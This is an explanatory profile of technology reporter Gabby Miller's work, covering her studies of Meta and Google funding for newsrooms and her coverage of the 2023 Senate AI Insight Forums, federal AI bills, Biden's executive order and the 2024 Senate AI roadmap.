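# Gabby Miller's reporting on AI legislation and technology governance in the United States

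## Who is Gabby Miller, and what kind of reporting does she do?

Gabby Miller is an American technology policy reporter. She covers the laws, regulations and court cases that affect AI developers, social media companies and other technology firms. She came to the subject through the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, where she studied how technology companies fund the news industry. In 2023 and 2024 she was a staff writer at Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit website about technology and government. She later joined Politico, a politics and policy news company, where she writes for the Morning Tech newsletter.

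Her Tech Policy Press biography, *Gabby Miller*, lists the first two posts and her studies at Vassar College and Columbia's Graduate School of Journalism. The firmest evidence for the third is an issue of Morning Tech from 20 November 2025 with her byline, *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025). By then she was one of several people producing the newsletter. Four weeks earlier, Roush (2025) had reported in *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter* that Miller's colleague Katherine Long would anchor it.

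### Counting technology money in journalism

An early biography of Miller in Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press that publishes much of the Tow Center's work, lists two assignments. She first covered the business of news for the Journalism Crisis Project, a joint venture of the centre and the magazine. She then led the centre's research on "platforms and publishers", meaning companies such as Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) and the news organisations whose work circulates on their services.

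Miller's first assignment led to Columbia Journalism Review's *More than 6,150 news workers were laid off amid the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), which counted 6,154 people laid off by American news organisations between March 2020 and August 2021. Her sources were company announcements, press reports, tips sent through an online form, and the notices that some states require employers to file before large layoffs. The numbers were checked through more than 200 emails and phone calls. She left out voluntary buyouts and most furloughs because she wanted to measure permanent losses, and where nobody would give a figure she entered a 1. The total is therefore probably too low, as she acknowledged. The checking also revealed that a rival count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had wrongly attributed more than 3,100 layoffs at the Cosmopolitan Hotel in Las Vegas to Cosmopolitan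 magazine.

Funding from technology companies was a side issue in that report. Google and Facebook had committed a combined $262 million to newsrooms and fact-checking projects early in the pandemic, and Miller wrote that the grants helped many recipients but also made the news industry more reliant on the two companies.

In a February 2022 case study in Columbia Journalism Review, she examined what such money did inside Examiner Media, a small company that prints four free weeklies in the Hudson Valley, north of New York City. Its publisher, Adam Stone, had won $75,000 from Substack, which hosts paid newsletters, to start one. Stone told her that Substack would keep 85 percent of the newsletter's revenue in the first year and 10 percent after that, terms that made the award look more like a cash advance than a grant. He had also won a place in a Meta training programme, with a grant whose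 size he could not disclose, and an undisclosed sum from Google.

After six months, Stone's newsletter had about 3,200 subscribers, 300 of them paying, and he credited Meta's training with turning short spikes in sign-ups into steady growth. Substack's cofounder Hamish McKenzie declined an interview but said by email that the work so far was encouraging, though it was too early for broad conclusions. One publisher cannot represent local news in general, and Stone was unusual even within Substack's programme, where most of the other winners were independent writers. The undisclosed sums were the more general problem, and a year later Miller tried to add them up for the whole country.

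Columbia Journalism Review's *Where did Facebook's funding for journalism really go?* (2023), which Miller wrote with contributions from Jueni Duyen Tran and Hana Joy, examines what followed a pledge Facebook made in 2019. Emphasising local news, the company had promised $300 million over three years for news programmes, partnerships and content around the world. No law required it to disclose who received the money, and it kept no public register. The Tow Center therefore went through every programme Facebook had announced since 2018 that paid American local newsrooms directly, and built a database of the recipients. It could trace $29,871,913 paid to 559 news organisations between 2018 and 2022.

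| Type of programme | Years | Total traced | Recipients | Most to one recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 grants | 2020 | $16,492,813 | 457 | $155,000 |
| Accelerators (training with a grant attached) | 2018–2022 | $11,621,500 | 152 | $240,000 |
| Community Network grants | 2019–2020 | $1,757,600 | 76 | $25,000 |

The recipients in the table add up to more than 559 because 133 organisations received more than one grant. More than half of the money was pandemic relief, which nobody could have planned when the company made its pledge. The Boston Globe and Newsday got $390,000 each, while 239 outlets got only $5,000 each. Accelerator grants fell from nearly $3.7 million in 2021 to about $1.8 million in 2022, when Meta laid off 11,000 employees, including several senior people from its journalism programmes.

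The $29.9 million does not show how much of its $300 million pledge Meta delivered, because the pledge was global and covered more than grants, and the count left out one-off gifts (the Texas Tribune alone had received $2.5 million), fellowships, programmes with several funders, and payments for the right to show publishers' articles. Miller instead compared the $29.9 million with Meta's payments to show articles. According to the news site Semafor, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post together received $53.5 million a year from Meta, nearly twice as much as the database shows going to 559 newsrooms over five years.

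Even the announcements were not fully reliable. Eleven days after publication, the centre issued corrections because the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) had confirmed that four media companies on a published list of grant winners never received the grants. The ICFJ also supplied the missing amounts for 17 others.

Meta did not respond to a request for comment. The people who had worked with its money mostly defended it. Nancy Lane, chief executive of the Local Media Association, which had helped Meta distribute grants, wrote on LinkedIn that the company's withdrawal would hurt. Tim Griggs, whose firm ran most of the Accelerators, told the centre that the news industry was in a fight for survival and said of the means, "I don't care just as long as we make it through." Newsrooms that had taken his courses were overwhelmingly positive. Some that had received only the $5,000 were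 less positive after later applying for other Meta programmes and being rejected or getting no reply.

Her biographies make a stronger claim about why the companies gave the money than her evidence supports. Tech Policy Press credits her with uncovering how large technology companies invested in news "to advance their own policy interests". The Meta study establishes who received how much, but it reports only that many people had suggested, to the centre and to others, that the programmes were partly public relations, meant to win goodwill from publishers while the companies lobbied against laws that would make them pay for news. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *A Tow Center Year in Review* (2022), the centre also published timelines that set Google's and Meta's spending in Canada beside the progress of such a law there. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show what the companies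 intended.

Covering the Canadian bill also gave the project practice in reconstructing a policy debate from what each witness said, a method that matters for Miller's later work on AI. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Everything to know about Canada's Online News Act hearings* (2022), the Tow Center reviewed 32 opening statements from seven parliamentary hearings and arranged them by argument, placing claims near their rebuttals. Meta's policy director Kevin Chan told the committee that publishers benefited from Facebook, which had sent them 1.9 billion clicks in a year, and that the company might stop carrying news in Canada. A few lines later, the head of a community newspaper association responds that small towns have too few people to turn clicks into revenue.

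### Three employers and their readers

Foundations fund the Tow Center's research, among them Knight, Ford, MacArthur and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Its founding director, Emily Bell, has said that the centre takes no money from Google or Meta. Miller reported that remark in Columbia Journalism Review's *Tow Center newsletter* (2022), in a dispatch from a journalism festival in Perugia, Italy. Google and Meta had helped fund the festival, and Miller disclosed in the dispatch that two of its other backers also funded her employer. The centre wrote for journalists and researchers who might want to reuse its data, so it published long method sections, lists of what its counts omitted, and corrections. This approach also meant that a single study could take months.

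Tech Policy Press, where Miller worked, is free to read and asks its readers for donations. Agor's *Gabby Miller*, a speaker profile from her time there, lists her subjects as AI policy, the regulation of platforms and lawsuits against them, and the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online services. The site's articles suit people who follow such laws closely and want to know who said what, as did several of her formats. Her tracker of the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door Senate meetings in the autumn of 2023, was a single page that she added to as the meetings took place. She also wrote previews of the week's hearings, votes and court dates. After a new bill or ruling, she sometimes published short comments from lawyers, academics and advocates under their own names. Her podcast reports combined recordings of the people involved with her own narration.

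Miller's basic format at Politico is the newsletter item, a few short paragraphs under a headline in capitals. One item in the November 2025 issue covers a bill that would make companies liable for what their algorithms recommend. In four paragraphs, Miller names the two senators sponsoring it, the law they want to amend and the Supreme Court cases that preceded the bill, and gives the senators' argument. Shorter sections of the issue list people changing jobs, summarize other outlets' stories in one sentence each, and give a schedule of the day's events.

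Sponsors and subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's professional service, pay for the newsletter. Its job moves and calendar suggest that its readers are lobbyists, congressional staff, company lawyers and advocates. At least one advocacy group, Demand Progress, reads it. The group had signed a letter to Congress that the issue covered, and it posted a copy of the issue on its website. That day's sponsor was a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Its advertisement, which was labeled, urged Congress to reject a bill on app stores, and none of the day's items dealt with that bill. Still, Miller once traced technology companies' payments to newsrooms, and she now writes for a newsletter that sells advertising space to their trade association.

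Some of the early news that subscribers pay for comes from unnamed sources. The issue quotes a person close to the House Republican leadership, to whom Politico granted anonymity, on the prospects of a proposal still under negotiation. Outsiders cannot check such a remark the way they could check a row in the Meta database. An item under Miller's name may also rest on someone else's reporting, because five colleagues helped with the issue and the text credits particular interviews and documents to them.

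### Whose opinions they are

In all of these formats, Miller mainly reports other people's positions. *AI Charges Conversations at International Journalism Festival* (Miller, 2024) comes closest to her own voice on AI. It is a first-person account of her return to Perugia, where she chaired a panel on AI and the news, but the strong opinions in it are the panellists'. Bell, whom Miller identifies as her former employer, called the claim that it is too soon to regulate AI a "gaslighting mechanism". Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued that regulation could encourage newsrooms to adopt AI by making the tools trustworthy. The Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur warned that governments could use the same kind of rules to crush press freedom.

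Miller is more cautious in her own sentences. She wrote that AI's effect on the future was unclear and that the news industry was serious about both using and regulating it. In the work described here, she does not say how dangerous AI is or which rules governments should adopt.

She has been a little more open with her opinions about social media. In the 2024 article she described the period before Europe's recent technology laws as "two decades of relative lawlessness". She ended her 2022 dispatch from Perugia by suggesting that well-meaning journalism programmes may not be enough if the companies that house them often act against press freedom. These two judgments about platforms are weak evidence of her views on AI, though a reader may infer from them a general sympathy for regulation.

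### How a bill becomes law, and what a president can do alone

Much of her reporting on Congress depends on how far a proposal has advanced. A member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, and it goes to a committee that handles the subject. The committee may hold a hearing, normally in public, where witnesses testify and answer members' questions. The chair, who comes from the majority party, has the most say in who testifies. A hearing does not change the bill, and committees often hold hearings on general topics without a bill to consider.

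The next stage is the markup, when committee members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. Those that do still need floor time for a vote by all members, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and reach that vote. The House and Senate must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

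Supporters of a measure that would struggle to pass on its own sometimes attach it to a larger bill that Congress passes every year. In November 2025, President Donald Trump wanted to attach AI preemption, a federal law overriding state AI laws, to the annual defence bill.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can direct only what the Constitution or existing law already lets the president and those agencies do. In the same month, Miller described a draft order from documents her colleagues had obtained. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to publish a review of the ones it found "onerous", but it did not itself strike down any of them. A later president can revoke an executive order with a signature, whereas undoing a federal law takes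 another act of Congress or a court ruling.

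## What did she find out about the Senate's closed AI forums of 2023?

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, announced a series of AI forums to supplement committee hearings. At a hearing, senators take turns asking questions for five minutes each, often on unrelated points. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer argued that this format would not produce good AI policy. The technology was changing too fast, Congress had little earlier law to build on, and even experts weren't sure which questions to ask. He wanted people who disagreed to debate the main problems around one table and do "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

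Senator Chuck Schumer hosted the forums with the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. They held nine between 13 September and 6 December 2023.

The first forum drew more than 65 senators and 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Each guest had three minutes to speak, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023). The other senators could not ask questions, and neither reporters nor the public could watch. Schumer told reporters that day that later forums could be open, Axios (2023) reported, but all nine stayed private. At the third and fourth forums, however, guests answered questions from attendees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*, and a guest at the seventh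 later praised the senators' questions.

### How Miller rebuilt the record

Miller published a full record of the Senate Rules Committee's open hearing on AI and elections in September 2023, in *Transcript* (Miller, 2023), but she had no such record of the closed forums. Eight days after the first forum, she started *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which she added to until 8 December. She wanted to learn "what ideas, individuals, and organizations are influencing lawmakers", and she asked participants to send her documents and details.

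For the first forum, Miller had to rely on official statements, guests' remarks to the press, and leaks. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried, one attendee described the discussion anonymously because of the forum's rules. From the second forum on, guests talked to Miller under their own names, and she could read what many of them had submitted. Bourgon (2023) mentions in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that the organisers asked guests for written statements of up to five pages beforehand, and Schumer's office published statements from the forums. Miller combined these accounts and statements with the hosts' opening remarks, emails, posts on X and links to other outlets' coverage.

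This method favours guests who readily talk to reporters. Most of those who spoke to her by name came from universities, think tanks, unions and advocacy groups. Company executives mostly appear in the tracker through their written statements or other guests' descriptions of them. The tracker was still the fullest public account available to at least one national magazine. At the end of the year, *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) sent Fortune's readers to Tech Policy Press for details of individual sessions.

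### Who got a seat

The nine guest lists have 22, 21, 15, 16, 18, 16, 19, 17 and 21 names, for a total of 165. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, were the only people who came twice, so there were 163 different guests. Organisations returned more often than individuals. Microsoft and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, each sent someone to three of the later forums, a different person each time.

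After six forums, Miller counted 108 attendees, including 44 from industry, nearly forty from civil society, fourteen from academia and two state officials. Industry's share was much higher at the first forum, where around 60 percent of the guests, or about 13 of 22, were well-known figures from technology companies. At the next five, industry held at most about 31 of 86 seats, a little over a third. Civil rights and union leaders also attended the first forum, so Lazzaro's article is wrong to describe it as consisting only of powerful technology executives. Still, the complaint that executives dominated the series fits the first forum far better than the later ones.

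The opening forum, which had the most famous executives, also had by far the largest audience of senators. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the eighth forum, and five attended any part of the ninth. Staff made up some of the difference. Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that he saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes.

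In Miller's count after six forums, "civil society" includes unions, civic groups and think tanks as far apart as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Not all of these groups oppose industry. ITIF, for example, wanted Congress to amend liability law partly because it feared that lawsuits over AI's output would chill innovation. Individual guests can also be hard to categorize. Schmidt attended the ninth forum as chair of a think tank he had founded. Miller's published breakdown of the fourth forum covers only 14 of the 16 guests, and the missing two are probably a union economist and the head of a technology trade association.

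Such counts are good evidence of access, but they can't show how long anyone spoke, whom the senators believed, or what the companies told them in private meetings. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended the first forum, told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organisers had taken care to invite a balanced group, but that it remained to be seen whom the senators would listen to.

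Speaking time was apparently uneven at the fourth forum, which covered "high impact" uses of AI. The sixteen guests had two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if divided equally. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of the time, though none of them gave a figure. Facial recognition was a major topic that day, and the loose format let people speak more freely than at a hearing. Ton-That reportedly described how Ukraine had used Clearview to identify Russian soldiers and how the software had helped track down child predators. A labour leader replied that others had used facial recognition to watch workers and identify protesters.

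Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, and Ton-That count equally in a tally of guests, but Harrison didn't get to say everything she wanted to. Representatives of financial companies had talked mainly about what AI had done for banking, and she wanted to say more about algorithms that treat communities of color unfairly. "There just wasn't enough time for me to raise my hand again," she told Miller.

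### The p(doom) question

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. He asked in particular about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He also asked for their "p(hope)".

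Four guests told Miller how they had answered the question or what they thought of it. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI. He gave a probability in the double digits and saw little use in a more exact figure. He considered 50 percent (a coin flip), 25 percent (two heads in a row) and about 17 percent (Russian roulette) all unacceptably high. In his written statement, he argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems.

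Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question. He called the threat "a decision problem" because, unlike tomorrow's weather, the outcome depends on what people choose to do.

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF, would not give a number either, but for nearly the opposite reason. She rated the danger about as high as that of other hypothetical and unproven catastrophes, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* had urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose, uncertain claims.

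Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, described a different disagreement to Miller. He said many guests thought AGI was coming soon but argued over whether it should be the main doomsday scenario. Fidutam was concerned that discrimination and disinformation, which AI already made worse, might "snowball" into dangers on that scale. The tracker does not include a p(doom) from Bell.

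In Miller's account, Russell also said that several guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that this "coincided almost perfectly" with having a financial interest as an employee of an AI company or an investor in one. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited such people to a discussion of extreme risk.

The remark is hard to check. Miller did not name the guests who answered zero, and none of the four people she quoted on the question worked for an AI company, although Anthropic, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all had someone in the room. Russell also had a position to defend, because he had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Even if he remembered the answers correctly, they would not prove that money had shaped anyone's beliefs, since people who see no danger in AI have less reason to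 avoid working on it or investing in it. The guests also discussed the opposite suspicion, that companies such as OpenAI play up the dangers to get rules that keep competitors out. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected it.

Other reporting confirms the exchange. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) quotes one participant who called it "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not reveal his own estimate. He also told reporters that some guests were less alarmed about catastrophic risk than he had expected. Russell's remark suggests that the choice of guests may explain this, which is a less reassuring explanation.

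Some critics thought the question itself was a mistake. Less than two weeks later, in *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, Bender and Hanna (2023) described an "alarmist fixation" on p(doom) and said that data privacy laws were overdue. Their podcast guest was Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press, and they listed Miller's tracker among their references.

### "Big bets" on military AI

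Miller considered that afternoon's forum, on national security, perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Its 21 guests included representatives of two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers. Most of the others came from technology and defence companies or had held senior posts in the military and government.

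Miller counted eight references to China, its government or its investors in Schumer's opening remarks, which were about 450 words long. Schumer questioned Schmidt first, and Schmidt called for more government funding, as did most of the technology companies' representatives. They wanted the government to "make big bets on AI" and the Pentagon to become a better customer for their products. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Axios that AI should get one percent of the Pentagon's budget.

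Matthew Biggs, the engineers' union president, objected at the forum. He reminded the others that they were discussing "billions and billions of taxpayer dollars" for something they were not sure about, and he asked for strict oversight of the spending. He also wanted people to take part in every national security decision, and the government to do its core work itself rather than contract it out.

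The ACLU was more concerned with the law than with the money. Its representative, Patrick Toomey, wrote to Miller that agencies had raced to adopt AI while enforceable safeguards for civil rights had "barely taken shape". In its written statement, the ACLU warned against a "two-tiered approach", with firm rules for most of the government and sweeping exemptions for defence and intelligence. The Brennan Center listed existing exemptions, including some in the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had issued five weeks earlier.

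Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who now runs a consulting firm, remembered the discussion differently. She told Miller that nobody had proposed adopting AI "willy nilly" and that responsible use was a background condition throughout. Miller reported that the guests said little about whether to spend more on military AI or about the dangers of doing so.

Schumer said after the meeting that there was agreement on the need for more investment in defence AI, Axios reported. Biggs had asked for oversight and had not opposed all spending, so the two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, but Schumer's does not mention any objections. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* also omitted the objections and, citing attendees, described the session as more straightforward than the morning's.

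### The other six forums

Miller's entries for the remaining forums vary in length, but in each she identified at least one real difference of opinion or interest.

| Forum | Subject | Guests | A difference Miller reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 13 September | General | 22 | Whether to create a new AI agency or rely on existing bodies |
| Second, 24 October | Innovation | 21 | How much regulation is reasonable |
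| Third, 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Unions wanted a say in how employers use AI; a trade group with three members present stressed productivity |
| Fifth, 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Whether existing law can handle AI-aided voter intimidation |
| Sixth, 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Whether Section 230, which shields websites from liability for users' posts, should cover AI's output |
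| Seventh, 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Actors wanted a federal right to their voice and likeness; film studios had free-speech concerns |

Miller cited a post by the director and writer Justine Bateman pointing out that only one of the first 43 forum guests was an artist. Unions were somewhat better represented, with 13 of the 127 attendees at the first seven forums.

### The argument over closed doors

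Objections began before the first forum. In June, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wrote to Schumer about earlier private briefings for senators, saying that "the work of the Congress should be conducted in the open", according to VentureBeat. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called private meetings between Congress and billionaires "just plain wrong", according to CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren criticizes upcoming closed-door AI summit between senators, tech leaders*. She attended anyway, and complained afterwards that senators had to sit there without asking questions. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, did not attend and called the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

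Miller noted that some reporters asked how anyone could hold the participants accountable for what they said behind closed doors, while others dismissed the event as "scripted political theater".

Rounds defended the closed format by saying that executives would speak "perhaps a little more freely" in private, according to Fox News' *Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation*. Several people who attended the forums found them useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told the press that she had expected the first one to be a "nothingburger" but had learned a lot. Young said before the seventh that he was "frankly a little surprised" at how little the participants disagreed about government's role, though as a host he had an interest in the series looking like a success. Lazzaro reported Capps's argument that, with no cameras in the room, no senator was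 trying to produce a partisan moment for television.

Mark Surman, who heads the Mozilla Foundation, told Miller he was surprised by how calmly the sixth forum discussed open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The public debate had become a fight between two camps, and he had expected the same at the forum.

Warren's complaint about questions was much weaker after the format changed, but her complaint about the press still applied. Miller's interviews somewhat weaken Rounds's case, because many guests willingly repeated their arguments to a reporter under their own names. The executives he had in mind may have been more guarded, and few of them spoke to her. Guests told her far more about their own arguments than about the senators' replies, so most of those replies are missing from the tracker.

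## What did she report on AI bills, the Senate roadmap and the White House in 2023 and 2024?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the third and fourth forums, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI. Miller covered it the next day in *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!* (Miller, 2023), a guide to that week's many AI policy events. She described the order as an attempt to establish oversight quickly while Congress worked on broader rules.

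### Biden's executive order

Miller relied on other outlets for the order's details and credited them. She cited MIT Technology Review for two of the main requirements, that the Commerce Department write guidance on labelling AI-generated content and that developers share safety test results for new models that might threaten national security. She herself observed that the order dealt "in large part" with national security and gave new duties to the secretaries of defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence, though nearly every federal agency had some part in it.

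The reactions she quoted were favourable. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, praised the White House for addressing AI that employers, landlords and benefits agencies already used. Schumer called the order a "crucial step" but said that any executive order is limited and that it was "now on Congress to augment, expand, and cement this massive start with legislation".

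Miller ended by writing that it was not yet clear whether the week's activity would lead to effective governance, and that the European Union's AI Act was the only substantial legislation close to becoming law.

The order had little effect on the forums that week. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, told Miller she had worried that it would change the discussion at the fourth forum, but it "did not at all". She said that most of the order was still very general and that the guests' proposals were more concrete.

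Miller's work on Congress also touched on what federal agencies could do without a new law. In the tracker, she noted that the AI commitments the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security had made in 2023 were voluntary. Her transcript of the Senate's September 2023 hearing on AI and elections covers a narrower dispute at the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the commission, testified that it could already stop a candidate from fraudulently posing as a rival. But the commission had deadlocked that summer over whether it could regulate deceptive AI-generated ads, and was taking public comments. Potter wanted the commission to declare that the existing ban covered AI, and Congress to extend the ban from candidates to everyone.

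### Five bills

Miller described five AI bills in the tracker, mostly in a sentence or two each.

| Bill | Senate sponsors she named | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| REAL Political Ads Act | Klobuchar, Booker, Bennet | Require a disclaimer on political ads that use AI-generated images or video |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770) | Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons, Collins | Ban deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates |
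| AI Labeling Act (S. 2691) | Schatz, Kennedy | Make companies label AI-generated content |
| NO FAKES Act (a draft in 2023) | Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis | Restrict digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness made without consent |
| Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (S. 3050) | The four forum hosts | Set up rewards for finding security flaws, and require reports on data sharing, financial regulation and military AI |

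Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, chaired the Rules Committee, which handles election law. She introduced the disclaimer bill in May 2023, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2023), and the Protect Elections bill that September. Miller called the second bill "a total ban" on using AI to generate deceptive depictions of candidates in political ads, which makes it sound broader than it was. The bill would prohibit distributing such material, according to a law firm's summary, Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills* (2024), and Klobuchar told the September hearing that it made exceptions for parody and satire.

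Even so, it raised free-speech concerns. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, said at the hearing that senators had to carefully examine any proposal to restrict protected speech. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that a labelling rule could apply to something as harmless as automatic captions in a campaign video.

Other guests at the elections forum doubted that labels would do enough. Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League cited a news report that Adobe had sold AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict. Adobe had labelled them as synthetic, but Eisenstat told Miller that a label at the point of sale doesn't prevent all the harm once people start sharing an image.

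On the day of that forum, Meta announced that it would require advertisers to disclose AI in political ads on its platforms. Microsoft had announced its own election measures the day before and also endorsed Klobuchar's ban. Miller wrote, without naming critics, that such voluntary commitments are often criticized as a way to avoid regulation. Klobuchar welcomed the announcements but said, "we need laws in place and we can't just rely on voluntary steps."

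The film studios were not yet ready to support NO FAKES. Ben Sheffner, a lawyer at the Motion Picture Association, told Miller that the group was working with the sponsors' staff on stronger First Amendment protections. It also objected to any rule forcing studios to put "made with AI" labels on film scenes.

### The Senate roadmap

The forum hosts released their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix noted in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024) that Schumer had previewed it earlier that month at an exhibition organised by Eric Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

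The senators sorted their recommendations into funding, new legislation and areas for further study. They requested funding for research at several science agencies, chip design, defence, and the offices that test AI systems and enforce export controls. They also asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would formally establish a shared national resource for AI researchers.

Miller and her colleagues listed many proposals under the heading of new legislation, including retraining for workers, protection against AI-generated child abuse imagery and a possible ban on "social scoring". This heading makes the senators sound more decided than they were, because in several entries they only asked committees to consider whether a law was needed. One of those entries covers the unauthorised use of a person's voice and likeness, the subject of the NO FAKES draft. The senators were firmer on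 privacy, supporting "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law".

The topics for further study included AGI, AI's effect on local news, and a review of gaps in financial regulation, which the hosts had already proposed in S. 3050. The senators wrote that there was a "significant level of uncertainty" about AGI and no widely agreed definition. They encouraged committees to define it with the help of experts, assess how likely it was and how large the risks would be, and then develop a suitable policy. Schumer and his co-hosts, who had asked forum guests for their p(doom) five months earlier, set no deadline in the passage on AGI.

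Miller and her colleagues left the roadmap's best-known number, $32 billion, out of their summary. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) explained that the hosts wanted annual federal spending on AI outside defence to reach at least that amount, the level recommended by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They proposed emergency funding to close the gap. Several critics whom Miller quoted the next day mentioned the figure without saying it was annual. While the roadmap called for more spending, a Republican bill that Axios (2024) reported on in June would cut the Commerce Department's budget by 9 percent and that of its standards institute, which housed the government's AI safety testing, by 3 percent.

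### "Mostly disappointment"

The day after the release, Miller and her editor, Justin Hendrix, published *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). They collected 20 statements, some sent to them directly and others already public. By a rough count, fourteen are mainly critical, four mix praise with criticism and two are favourable. At least eight of the people quoted had been guests at a forum, so many of the complaints came from people the senators had already heard.

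Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had both attended the second forum and worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The White House published the Blueprint in 2022 as a set of principles on matters such as privacy, discrimination and the right to a human alternative. Nelson wrote that a year behind closed doors had produced a document "stripped of our shared values of public benefit, corporate accountability" and protection of basic rights.

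Venkatasubramanian's view had changed sharply since the autumn. After the second forum, he told Miller that even many of the business guests had talked of needing "rules of the road". In May he saw "deep giveaways for defense projects" and "superficial lip service" to civil rights and accountability, and he complained that the senators had not built on the Blueprint or Biden's order. Both he and Nelson had an interest in seeing Congress adopt their earlier work, which Miller and Hendrix described above each statement.

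Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made the most serious accusation. They argued that there was already plenty of evidence and ideas about what to do, and that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" while time to pass a law ran out. The forums took time, but committees kept working, and the Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections the day the hosts released the roadmap. According to Frazier, Schumer replied to critics that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, and that he expected them to produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. None of the five bills in Miller's tracker passed by then. That supports Kak and West on the delay, though it doesn't show that anyone intended it.

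Cody Venzke of the ACLU criticized the senators for acknowledging only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning worse outcomes for some groups. He pointed to well-documented cases, such as tenant-screening software that wrongly attributes criminal or eviction records to people with similar names. He wanted the law to require audits, a human alternative, and notice when AI helps make a decision about someone. He also objected that the senators supported more money for military and intelligence AI with almost no binding safeguards, much as his colleague Patrick Toomey had argued at the ninth forum.

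Some critics claimed more than the evidence supports. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, wrote that companies like Clearview AI, Microsoft and Amazon had received far more air time than human rights groups, but Miller's guest lists for the last eight forums include nobody from Amazon. The senators did address regulation, writing that existing civil rights and consumer protection laws must apply to AI and that committees could add testing and transparency requirements for high-risk uses if necessary. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, credited them with raising discrimination and privacy but regretted that they had not proposed a dedicated regulator or done more about competition.

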